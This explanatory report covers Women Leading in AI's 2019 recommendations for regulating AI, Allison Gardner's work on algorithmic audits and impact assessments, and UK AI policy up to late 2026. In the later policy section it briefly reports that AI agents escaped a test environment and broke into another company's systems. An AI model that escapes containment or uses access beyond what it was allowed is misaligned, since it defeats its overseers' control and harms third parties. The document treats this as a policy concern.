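# The Women Leading in AI report of 2019, "10 Principles of Responsible AI", and Allison Gardner's part in it

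## The report, its launch and Allison Gardner's part in it

"10 Principles of Responsible AI" is a policy report on how government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Women Leading in AI, a British network of people working in technology, science, politics, business and think tanks, launched it at the Houses of Parliament in 2019. The report called for AI rules modelled on those for medicines, a regulator able to audit and fine, and duties on employers towards workers whose jobs they automate. Allison Gardner, one of the network's founders, was then a lecturer at Keele University in Staffordshire. She has been a Labour MP since July 2024.

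The exact day of the launch is uncertain. Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*, an account by a London consultancy that attended, gives only the year, 2019, as does AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue of 167 such documents. RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti*, a biography of Gardner's co-founder, mentions a "2018 report", which is probably a slip. The report was out by June 2019, because Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) included it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI ethics documents released that month.

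### The ten recommendations

Shortened from the list that Best Practice AI printed, the recommendations are:

1. Regulate the deployment of AI in a way that mirrors the regulation of pharmaceuticals.
2. Establish an AI regulatory function to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines.
3. Create a Certificate of Fairness for AI systems, with criteria for each industry and a kite mark to display it.
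4. Make algorithm impact assessments mandatory where an organisation's AI significantly affects individuals.
5. Require public bodies that use AI for particular purposes to tell citizens when a machine makes a decision, how it does so and what would change the result.
6. Reduce the liability of companies that hold a Certificate of Fairness.
7. Compel employers to publish AI's impact on their workforce and to offer retraining to people whose jobs they automate.
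8. Compel companies that cannot redeploy those people to pay into a digital skills fund for them.
9. Carry out an audit of the skills that the country needs for AI.
10. Set up education and training to meet those needs, with a programme to bring young women and other underrepresented groups into technology.

In an algorithmic audit, someone outside the operator's own team checks a system's data, workings and results against a stated standard. An algorithm impact assessment, ideally made before a system is used, documents whom the system affects, how it could harm them and what the organisation will do about it. A kite mark, named after a British quality mark, is a symbol showing that a product meets a standard.

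The word "principles" in the title is a bit misleading. The part of the document that Jobin and colleagues analysed is headed "Summary of our proposed Recommendations", which is a better description. Most of the recommendations would need legislation, including those to fine companies, make employers pay into a fund and change the rules on liability. The certificate could start as a voluntary scheme. The skills audit and the training programme mainly need money and a willing department.

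This made the report unusual for its time. Jobin and colleagues collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. The typical "principle" in them was a value, such as transparency, which appeared in 73 documents, or justice and fairness, which appeared in 68. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents, and 24 were meant only for the issuer's own staff or members. Jobin and colleagues note a suspicion, already current in 2019, that companies favoured such soft guidance to avoid regulation. Only ten of the 84 documents were aimed at the public sector. They include the Women Leading in AI report in that group, with national and international policymakers as its audience. The report's interest in audits was more typical. It was mainly data protection offices and non-profit organisations that proposed audits, while companies tended to suggest technical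 fixes.

### The policy setting in 2018 and 2019

Some laws in force in Britain already applied to AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over automated decisions, which a computer system makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement, and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforced it in the UK. Equality and human rights law also applied to decisions, whether or not a machine had made them. Under the report's second recommendation, the new regulatory function would work alongside the ICO and issue fines for breaches of these existing laws.

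It would also work alongside the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which a UK Government press release describes as a body set up to give "independent, expert advice". The CDEI had no regulatory powers. By its own later count, it had three staff in 2018 and a budget of £2.5 million in 2019/20, though it grew to 46 staff by 2021. One of its first big jobs was a review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, for which it issued a call for evidence on 7 May 2019. One question it set itself was who should be responsible for governing and auditing such systems, to which Women Leading in AI had a direct answer. The CDEI published its review in November 2020.

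The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018, concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their fields. It suggested an AI code based on five overarching principles. The committee's chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, opened a Lords debate on the report on 19 November 2018 and described nine months of work and a high degree of unanimity among the members (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018). A group calling for a general AI regime in 2019 was therefore arguing against a recent, cross-party and near-unanimous view.

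A run of bad cases supported the group's position. Amazon had built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on its past hiring, which favoured men. According to slides from the Babraham Institute (2020), a life sciences research centre near Cambridge, the company could not fix the resulting bias and had to drop the tool. Press reports in October 2018 said that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The preference came from the historical data, not from a rule anyone had written, and someone had to examine the tool's output to find it, which is roughly the argument for auditing.

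The other standard example was COMPAS, a program that some American judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. ProPublica journalists reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements can be true of the same data when the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, so anyone who wants to certify a system as fair must first decide which measure to use.

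7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a reposted press article about the report, mentions a search engine whose results for "unprofessional hairstyles" were ethnically biased and a social network that showed certain job advertisements only to men. In the same article, Bartoletti complained that virtual assistants had subservient female voices by default, and said that society had to "stop churning out algorithms which discriminate against women and minorities".

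### How the network began

RegHorizon dates the launch of Women Leading in AI to May 2018 and credits it to Bartoletti, who advised businesses on privacy and chaired the Fabian Women's Network, part of a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner*, a profile on a website that promotes women in science and technology, says that Gardner co-founded the network in 2018. Most biographies of the two women say "co-founder". Each woman is sometimes called "founder" with no mention of the other, but there is no sign of a dispute.

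The network's first big event was a conference at the London School of Economics. Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written by a participant and posted on 5 June, says that Gardner organised it and Bartoletti chaired it. Gardner was then a teaching fellow in bioinformatics at Keele and a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme. The speakers included the MP Seema Malhotra, Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, Sue Daley of the industry body techUK, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, and Jade Leung of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who worked on the long-term governance of AI.

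The conference programme already included several of the report's later concerns. Catherine Colebrook, chief economist at the think tank IPPR, pointed to research suggesting that women are less likely than men to look for different kinds of work. According to the write-up, this means that women are unlikely to retrain, and so risk being left behind as automation reaches the low-skilled jobs that many of them hold. The report's demands on retraining and skills address that risk. Participants also asked whether someone should check algorithms for bias, and whether AI should be required to reflect the diversity of its users. The write-up also mentions Enron, the American energy company that had a fine code of ethics but ignored it, and collapsed after an accounting fraud. After a day on such questions, participants may understandably have wanted something firmer than another code, although no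 document traces a particular recommendation back to the conference.

### The launch in Parliament

Best Practice AI describes the room as packed. Bartoletti opened the evening by saying that responsible AI meant coming to terms with inequalities already present in society. Bryson called data "computation done in advance", because a dataset records past human decisions, including discriminatory ones, and a system trained on it starts from those decisions. Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport, said that time had run out for big technology companies to regulate themselves. Reema Patel spoke for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a new research body on data and AI, and Roger Taylor for the CDEI. Taylor observed that the people most affected by decisions about fairness do not have an equal share in making them.

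Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had concluded the year before that a general AI law would be premature, also spoke. Best Practice AI reports him as saying that regulation can create commercial opportunities and need not stifle them. He could believe that and still think such a law premature, so his presence did not necessarily mean he endorsed all ten recommendations. Daley openly disagreed with one of them, urging the audience to consider building the regulator out of an existing institution.

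It is harder to judge how much notice the report attracted. RegHorizon says that it "made waves" and that technology leaders, international institutions and the media backed many of its recommendations, but the claim comes from a founder's biography that names no backers. The independent evidence is more modest. The report received some press coverage, and Villegas, in *Women Confront AI Discrimination*, a short notice for an international audience, thought the list a reasonable conversation starter and picked out the offer of reduced liability. Bartoletti continued to call for a "kitemark" for systems that had passed a fairness audit. In 2022 she told the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, that the world needed a global one.

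### What Gardner did

Gardner co-founded the network and organised its 2018 conference. Her part in writing the report is much less clear. The inventories credit it to the network as a whole, and neither the accounts of the launch nor the founders' biographies show who drafted which recommendation, so none of the ten can safely be attributed to her. Best Practice AI does not name her among the launch speakers, though its list may be incomplete.

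Her own work did overlap with some of them. JUMP's *Allison Gardner*, a speaker biography from her time as a councillor, says that she worked on P7003, a project of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the international engineering association. UnBias (2018), a post about the Lords inquiry from a British research project on algorithms, gives the full name as the Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations. The "P" marks a standard still in preparation. Engineering standards of this sort are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. JUMP describes P7003 as providing a framework for algorithm impact assessments, so Gardner was helping to work out the technical detail of something the report wanted government to require. Ansgar Koene of UnBias had already drawn on his own involvement with the standard in written evidence to the Lords committee. ForHumanity's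 *Allison Gardner*, another biography, adds that she worked on AI standards with the British Standards Institution and its international counterpart, and was a consultant to organisations developing impact assessments.

Gardner also made the argument in a talk at a Microsoft venue in London, which Sekinah reports in *Symptoms and solutions to machine learning bias*. This was probably the ethics meetup that Microsoft wrote up in February 2019. Gardner discussed Amazon and COMPAS, then less familiar cases. She said that Black applicants to British universities were 21 times more likely to have their applications investigated for fraud. She also discussed an algorithm for deciding whether a report of child abuse should lead to a home visit. She objected to its data because neglect and abuse occur across all classes but people rarely report rich families, so a system that learns from reports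 will direct scrutiny, and possibly the removal of children, towards poor ones. This is a harder problem than a badly built model, because even a perfectly accurate prediction of who gets reported would be unfair.

The remedies she proposed in that talk partly overlap with the report's. She called for impact assessments and algorithmic audits, which are among the ten recommendations, and for changes in how universities and software companies recruit, which resembles the last one. She also wanted citizens' panels and a pause in the use of algorithms, especially in the public sector, neither of which is on the list. In July 2019 she took a gentler line on a panel at Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London. Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House* quotes her as saying that AI offers many advantages but that women are the most likely to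 suffer when organisations introduce it in a biased way.

Gardner later became Senior Scientific Adviser on AI at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies. Centre Think Tank's *Dr Allison Gardner MP interview* (2026) still lists that post and her Keele lectureship, but it is unclear whether she holds either today. In July 2024 she won Stoke-on-Trent South for Labour with a majority of 627. As of 2026 she sits on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises the department in charge of AI policy. She also co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal cross-party body. Her fellow co-chair in March 2025 was Lord Clement-Jones, according to APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025).

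## Approving and supervising AI: the medicines model and the proposed regulator

In Britain a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has licensed it. The system dates from the 1960s, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most software reaches the public without such a check, and legal action comes later, if somebody can show harm. Women Leading in AI wanted the government to treat AI more like a medicine and to set up a body to supervise it. The recommendation on medicines is one sentence long and doesn't specify how much of the system to copy.

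### From trial to withdrawal

After laboratory and animal tests, a drug company needs permission from the MHRA and a research ethics committee before it gives the drug to anyone. Early trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and look mainly for side effects. Later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. For a tool that sorts job applications, the laboratory stage might mean running it on old applications whose outcomes the employer already knows. The developer could then run the tool alongside human recruiters without acting on its results, and after that try it on a few live vacancies. Much would depend on what the testers looked for. Amazon's recruiting tool had learned from old applications, so it might have done well on them unless someone had compared its scores for men and women.

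To get a licence, the company must show that the drug is acceptably safe, that it works and that the factory can make it consistently. For AI, the requirement to show that a product works might change more than the safety requirement, although debates tend to concentrate on safety. An employer can now buy a CV-screening program that nobody has shown to pick better staff than the method it replaces.

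A medicine's licence covers particular illnesses, doses and groups of patients. A similar licence for AI would cover a particular task. A program approved to rank patients on a waiting list would need new evidence before a prison could use it to rank inmates.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale, because trials are too small and too short to reveal every problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and manufacturers have to report them too. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launching it, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report incidents and to keep checking results for different groups of people. It would probably catch fewer problems than drug monitoring does, because patients know which drug they took, but a rejected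 job applicant may not know that a program was involved.

Finally, the MHRA can suspend or revoke a licence and order a recall. An AI system that runs on the developer's own computers would be easier to recall than a medicine, since the developer can switch it off. Recalling an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, would be close to impossible because anyone may have kept a copy.

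### Where the analogy is weak

A pill's composition stays the same while it is on the market, but developers update AI systems constantly, and a customer can change how a system behaves by connecting it to new data or rewriting its instructions. If every update needed a new licence, developers would either stop improving their products or stop telling the regulator. The rules for medical devices partly solve this problem. The MHRA enforces these rules too, and they already cover software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. In October 2023 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, the developer sets out in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what limits it will stay within. Updates that follow the plan do not need a fresh approval. Medical devices might have been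 a better model than medicines for the recommendation.

The number of uses is harder to deal with. A drug trial needs a defined group of patients and a defined outcome. A general-purpose chatbot might draft a tenancy agreement and then discuss someone's chest pain, and no trial could cover everything its users will ask of it. Doctors do sometimes prescribe drugs for uses outside the licence, but then a trained professional takes responsibility for the decision, and most chatbot users have no such professional. A licence for the model alone would also leave out where and how people use the system. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, describes an argument that safety depends on these as well as on what the model can do.

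Harm is also harder to measure in AI than in medicine. Regulators can count deaths and strokes, but the COMPAS dispute showed that two reasonable measures of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program. I don't think this rules out the medicines model, because medicine has no single measure of harm either. The MHRA accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill, and it makes that judgement case by case. AI lacks a body with the authority to make such judgements.

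The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had sent a speaker to the launch, answered objections of this kind in a 2024 study of how governments regulate other high-tech sectors. It argued that governments already regulate other industries with complex, changing products whose risks are hard to measure. This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot be regulated at all, but a weaker defence of copying medicines regulation in particular. Pre-market approval looks workable for a system with one consequential job, such as screening applicants or deciding benefit claims, but much less so for a model that people can use for almost anything.

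### What the regulator would do

Under the full wording of the second recommendation, which Best Practice AI reproduced, the new body would issue notices, publish guidance and spread good practice, as well as handling audits, complaints and fines for breaches of data protection, equality and human rights law. It would also ensure that organisations fully explained their algorithms to users and opened them to public scrutiny.

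Some of these powers already existed. The ICO could carry out compulsory audits under the Data Protection Act 2018, order an organisation to stop using personal data in a certain way, and fine it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate an employer and issue a notice, but it could not impose fines, and victims of discrimination normally had to go to a court or tribunal. A regulator that could fine a company because its software discriminated would have been a substantial change. Its human rights powers would have had a narrower reach, because the Human Rights Act binds public authorities and not ordinary private companies.

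The regulator would also need both complaints and audits. A woman whose application fails cannot tell from her own case whether the program marks down women, because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. She may not even suspect it, since *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. A regulator that waited for complaints would miss most cases, so it would have to audit some systems on its own initiative, and it would need access to the operator's data to do so.

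Public scrutiny is the vaguest item. Publishing a fraud-detection program in full would help fraudsters, and companies would object that their code is a trade secret. The regulator could instead examine the code in private and publish its findings. This would probably achieve most of what public scrutiny is for, though it might not meet the requirement as worded.

### A new body or an existing one

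Sue Daley of techUK wanted the launch audience to consider using an existing institution, because she thought a separate body risked adding unnecessary complexity and duplicating effort. Her concern was reasonable. The ICO already enforced the GDPR, and under the recommendation a company with a biased hiring tool could have faced two regulators with power to fine it under the same law. The argument for a separate body is that AI cuts across every regulator's remit, and that a regulator with another main job will always have more pressing work.

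Having many regulators has not made AI easier to supervise. Britain has at least 13 with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, which covers a parliamentary hearing of 4 February 2026. The regulators told the hearing that new legal powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation.

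Allison Gardner raised much the same question about cyber security in early 2026, when she sat on the committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the debates collected in *Technology Sovereignty* (Gardner, 2026), she asked regulators whether a single cyber regulator would be a good idea, after hearing that some businesses had to deal with as many as 14. Ian Hulme of the ICO replied that a single body would have to ration its attention and might cover less ground than specialists who know their own sectors. Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom feared "a race to the bottom", in which one regulator sets minimum standards loose enough to apply everywhere, but she accepted that companies disliked having to "bounce between regulators". Both witnesses work for existing regulators and so had some reason to defend the present arrangement, but Hulme's point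 about rationing attention applies to any AI regulator that has to watch the whole economy.

Gardner had worked for several regulators, including the ICO, and for an NHS service that tried to give developers of AI and digital products a single point of contact with all the relevant bodies. She told the committee that this was "incredibly difficult" and that the staff were still fixing problems three years later. Her experience suggests that existing regulators may not coordinate well even if ministers ask them to, and that a new body working alongside them, as the 2019 report proposed, would have spent its early years negotiating with them.

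Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed an intermediate approach in a private member's bill. The bill would keep the sector regulators and create a central regulator to coordinate them, according to *The future of UK AI regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

Lord Clement-Jones's remark about commercial opportunities bears on whether to regulate at all. The usual reasoning is that customers buy more of a product they trust and that somebody has to be paid to do the checking. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, makes a similar case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, meaning the testing and checking of AI systems. It also cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year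 to labour productivity growth, and argues that the country will get the full benefit only if people trust the technology. These estimates cover AI as a whole, so they don't show how much regulation itself would add.

### UK policy from 2021 to 2026

For several years after 2019, ministers stayed close to the view of the 2018 Lords committee that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the Conservative government gave reasons to reconsider, including the risk that regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps, and promised a white paper. In that paper, published in March 2023, the government chose nearly the opposite of what Women Leading in AI had asked for. It decided against a new regulator and asked the existing ones to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's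 ability to contest decisions. The principles would not have legal force at first, and a team in central government would look for gaps.

The government created one new body in 2023, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests new models before and after release. It has no statutory powers, and developers cooperate by choice, whereas drug companies must show the MHRA their trials.

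Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto, and the King's Speech that July included a similar commitment. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) into law and make developers release their safety data. Evidence from October 2025, published by UK Parliament, mentions rumours of a further delay to the consultation on the bill. It also quotes the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would not have covered a biased hiring program. By 12 October 2026, according to Rough, the government had still not introduced legislation on the most powerful models. It had taken powers in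 the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

Pressure increased after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on which Gardner sits, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

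Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

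Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report on 14 September. The report is the closest thing in recent British policy to the first two recommendations of 2019. The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law lets developers pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot a problem.

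The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI Bill that would ban some uses outright and require prior approval for others with a high risk of harming human rights. Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. This keeps the medicines model for the cases where it works best, without requiring prior approval for everything else. The committee also wants a single, independent statutory regulator to take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Its proposals go further than the 2019 report in one respect, by placing duties on those who design AI as well as those who deploy it.

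The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the opening hearing on 13 October, at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing.

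It lists ten gaps in the British framework, several of which correspond to parts of medicines regulation. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or have their claims independently verified. They have no general duty to report incidents, and no authority has adequate power to restrict or halt a model. The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and said that the government should decide this and answer to Parliament for it. The remaining gaps concern access to models, controls on training and internal use, irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

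Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, which would mean mid-January 2027. Burnham has warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (4 December 2026).

### From unfair decisions to models that may need stopping

In 2019 Women Leading in AI was worried about systems already in use that were making unfair decisions about jobs, bail and advertising. By late 2026 much of the argument in Westminster was about frontier models and whether the state could stop one. The human rights report shows that the older concern remained, and *Guardrails for growth* proposes a framework of digital rights as one of five approaches. But the government's only specific promise of AI legislation since 2024 has been about the most powerful models.

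One likely reason is that the models became far more capable, and in summer 2026 MPs saw one act against its developer's intentions. Another is that a law for a handful of companies, most of them American, is easier to reconcile with a policy of economic growth than one that covers every employer with a screening tool.

The change of target affects how well the 2019 proposals would work. The first recommendation was about the deployment of AI, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a licence required only at the point of sale would have come too late. Medicines regulation deals with this by requiring a company to get permission before the first human trial and by letting the MHRA halt a trial that goes wrong. Applied to frontier AI, that would mean official control over how developers test and contain models internally, which is one of the gaps that the November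 committee identified.

The proposed regulator would have had more trouble, because it could issue notices and fines only for breaches of data protection, equality or human rights law. A model that helps someone design a weapon might not break any of these laws. To pause such a model, an official would need the power to act on the danger itself, and staff able to recognise it in time.

### Gardner on regulation as an MP

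Gardner was not a member of the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*. Her statements in Parliament are mostly about narrower subjects, and are consistent with the 2019 report but don't repeat it. In a July 2025 debate on misinformation, she asked the government about labelling AI-generated content and called for "new regulatory oversight with clear, enforceable standards and penalties". In a PoliticsHome article that November, she argued that regulation does not inhibit innovation and that good governance helps to build public trust and lasting growth. Lord Clement-Jones had made a similar argument at the launch.

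Gardner is more cautious about burdens on small firms. During the hearings on the cyber security bill, she worried about what new duties would mean for very small businesses, and called proportionality "a known principle within regulation". She asked several witnesses whether companies should have a legal duty to make a board member responsible for cyber risk, and asked more than once who is liable when responsibility is spread along a chain of suppliers. She also asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would make sure that regulators did not give conflicting guidance. He said that government departments oversee each regulator and that the Secretary of State would report on the whole system every five years.

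None of these remarks amounts to a call for licensing on the medicines model. In March 2026, she asked how ministers would audit the results of the government's £500 million fund for British AI, and complained that people use "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. Anyone drafting an AI Bill would have to distinguish these terms early on, because a regulator needs to know which products it covers.

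## Assessing a system, certifying it and explaining its decisions

Recommendations 3 to 6 would apply mainly to the organisations that make or use AI, whichever regulator enforced them. For example, an employer buying a hiring tool would first have to assess it. The tool might carry a certificate. If the employer were a public body, it would have to explain the tool's decisions to applicants, and somebody would have to be accountable for any harm.

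### The impact assessment

Recommendation 4 would make algorithm impact assessments compulsory for "organisations employing AI systems that have a significant effect on individuals", in the wording Best Practice AI printed. This covers companies as well as public bodies. Software that ranks job applicants, sets credit limits or decides benefit claims would clearly need an assessment, but a spam filter would not.

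In *Don't write off algorithms*, a September 2020 article, Gardner described several public uses of AI that she considered low-risk. Glasgow was trying out street lights that responded to noise, air pollution and footfall, and National Grid used drones and AI to inspect 7,200 miles of power lines. Neither would need an assessment under the recommendation. In another of her examples, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency halved its enforcement visits by giving risk scores to garages that carry out MOT tests, the annual check on whether a car is roadworthy. It is less clear whether this system would need an assessment, because the recommendation does not define "significant" and the scores, although they are about businesses, could matter a great deal to a mechanic who runs a garage alone and gets a bad one.

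Nor does it list the steps of an assessment. Gardner went through many of them in a 2020 interview about the IEEE standard she was helping to write, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Allison Gardiner* (the title misspells her name). For a hiring tool, they would run roughly as follows:

1. State the problem and ask whether AI is a good way to solve it. An employer that gets few applications from women will not change that by sorting applications faster.
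2. Work out whom the tool affects, and bring in people with different backgrounds to look for problems the developers have missed.
3. Check who is in the data, in what proportions, and where the data came from. Records from one region may be a poor guide to another.
4. Check the design, including which facts about a person the tool uses and how the developers dealt with missing or incorrect values.
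5. Choose measures of accuracy and fairness, and compare the results for different groups and combinations of groups, such as older Black women.
6. Plan how staff will use the tool, who can overrule it and how an applicant can complain.
7. Decide whether to go ahead.
8. Keep checking the results after launch.

Without the seventh step, an assessment can easily become paperwork for a decision managers have already made. Gardner said the IEEE standard had a "go/no-go clause", under which developers might conclude that they could not deploy a system ethically. The eighth step matters because a careful design can still fail in use. She described an American hospital algorithm for allocating beds. Its developers had tried hard to avoid bias, but it still discriminated against Black and Asian patients, and the hospital corrected it only because staff were monitoring the results.

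In her article, Gardner argued that AI was not good enough to award grades or grant visas, two kinds of decision that had just gone wrong. In August 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades in England. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. After a legal challenge, the Home Office also dropped a program that sorted visa applications by risk, based partly on nationality.

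This position is stricter than the 2019 report's, which would allow such systems if somebody assessed them. AI is far more capable now than in 2020, so the argument that the technology isn't good enough has weakened. But better technology would not have solved Ofqual's main problem. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, which contain very little information about an exceptional pupil at a school that usually does badly.

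Gardner also warned that legislators can weaken a duty to assess until it achieves nothing. By her account, New York City began with a good bill on impact assessments and ended up with a panel that could only review algorithms and make recommendations. After a year the panel had done nothing useful, because claims of intellectual property kept blocking its requests for information. A British employer that bought its hiring tool from a supplier could face the same problem, so a duty on the employer would need a matching duty on the supplier.

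Britain still has no general requirement for algorithm impact assessments, but the GDPR requires organisations to assess data protection risks before they process personal data in a high-risk way, and public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. A ministerial answer from about 2021, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, said that guidelines for government buyers of AI called for an equality impact assessment alongside the data protection one. Private employers have no equivalent duty to assess equality in advance. Responsible AI UK's one-page briefing, *Can we afford to automate gender inequality?*, recommends that the government require such assessments before deployment and set up a national register of high-risk systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants due diligence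 duties for developers too, which might help with New York's problem.

### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs with one employer. Its tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.6. American regulators have a rule of thumb, dating from 1978, that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If men and women had the same chance of reaching the shortlist, a gap this large would occur by luck less than one time in a hundred.

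The tool may still be making no errors. Suppose that, by the employer's own measure, 60 of the men and 36 of the women are qualified, and the tool shortlists exactly those people. It is then 100% accurate, but the ratio is still 0.6. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without rejecting any more men, the employer would have to shortlist 48 women, including 12 who are not qualified by its measure.

However, the measure itself may be biased. Suppose that "qualified" means resembling past recruits whom managers rated highly, and that managers tended to mark down people who had taken career breaks. Perhaps 54 of the women could do the job as well as the 60 men, but 18 of those women have taken a break and so don't count as qualified. The tool would reject a third of the capable women.

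| What an auditor compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 18% |
| Share shortlisted of those who meet the employer's measure | 100% | 100% |
| Share shortlisted of those who could do the job well | 100% | 67% |

An auditor who accepted the employer's measure could not calculate the last row. To find the missing 18 women, someone would have to ask how managers chose their ratings, or follow the careers of hires who had taken career breaks.

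### The Certificate of Fairness

Recommendation 3 left the criteria for certification to be defined "at industry level, similarly to food labelling regulations". This tool would pass if the recruitment industry required equal accuracy for men and women, but fail if it required a minimum ratio of 0.8. An industry that wrote its own criteria would be tempted to choose ones its products already met.

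In a keynote reported by Jisc, the digital services body for British universities and colleges, Gardner said that a system meeting one definition of "fair" is very likely to fail another, a point familiar from COMPAS. She also warned that developers can raise an accuracy figure simply by having a system predict the most common outcome. In the hiring example, a tool that rejected all 400 applicants would be right about 304 of them, and so 76% accurate.

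A food label gives the amount of salt so that shoppers can decide whether it is too much, but a fairness certificate gives only a verdict. A fairness label modelled on food labels would show shortlisting and error rates for each group. *Legal framework for artificial intelligence fairness reporting*, a 2022 law article, proposes that companies publish fairness reports as a less intrusive alternative to direct regulation.

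Either kind of label would be more useful to employers buying software than to applicants, who cannot choose which tool assesses them. A kite mark might even do applicants some harm, because someone who was rejected and saw an official-looking mark might be less inclined to question the result. In the London talk that Sekinah reported, Gardner cited evidence that the public already believes algorithms are 100% accurate.

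A certificate also could not guarantee that a tool was lawful, because British equality law sets no fixed ratio. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A ratio of 0.6 would help a woman to show the disadvantage, but the tool could still be lawful if the employer justified its measure. That would be hard if people with career breaks did the job equally well. Without a justification, even a tool with a ratio of 0.85 could be unlawful.

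If the certificate set a fixed ratio, an employer that met it by lowering the pass mark for women alone would also risk discriminating directly against men, because the Act generally lets employers favour an underrepresented group only when candidates are equally qualified. It would probably be better for the certificate to confirm that the employer had tested results by group, justified its measure and looked for a less harmful alternative.

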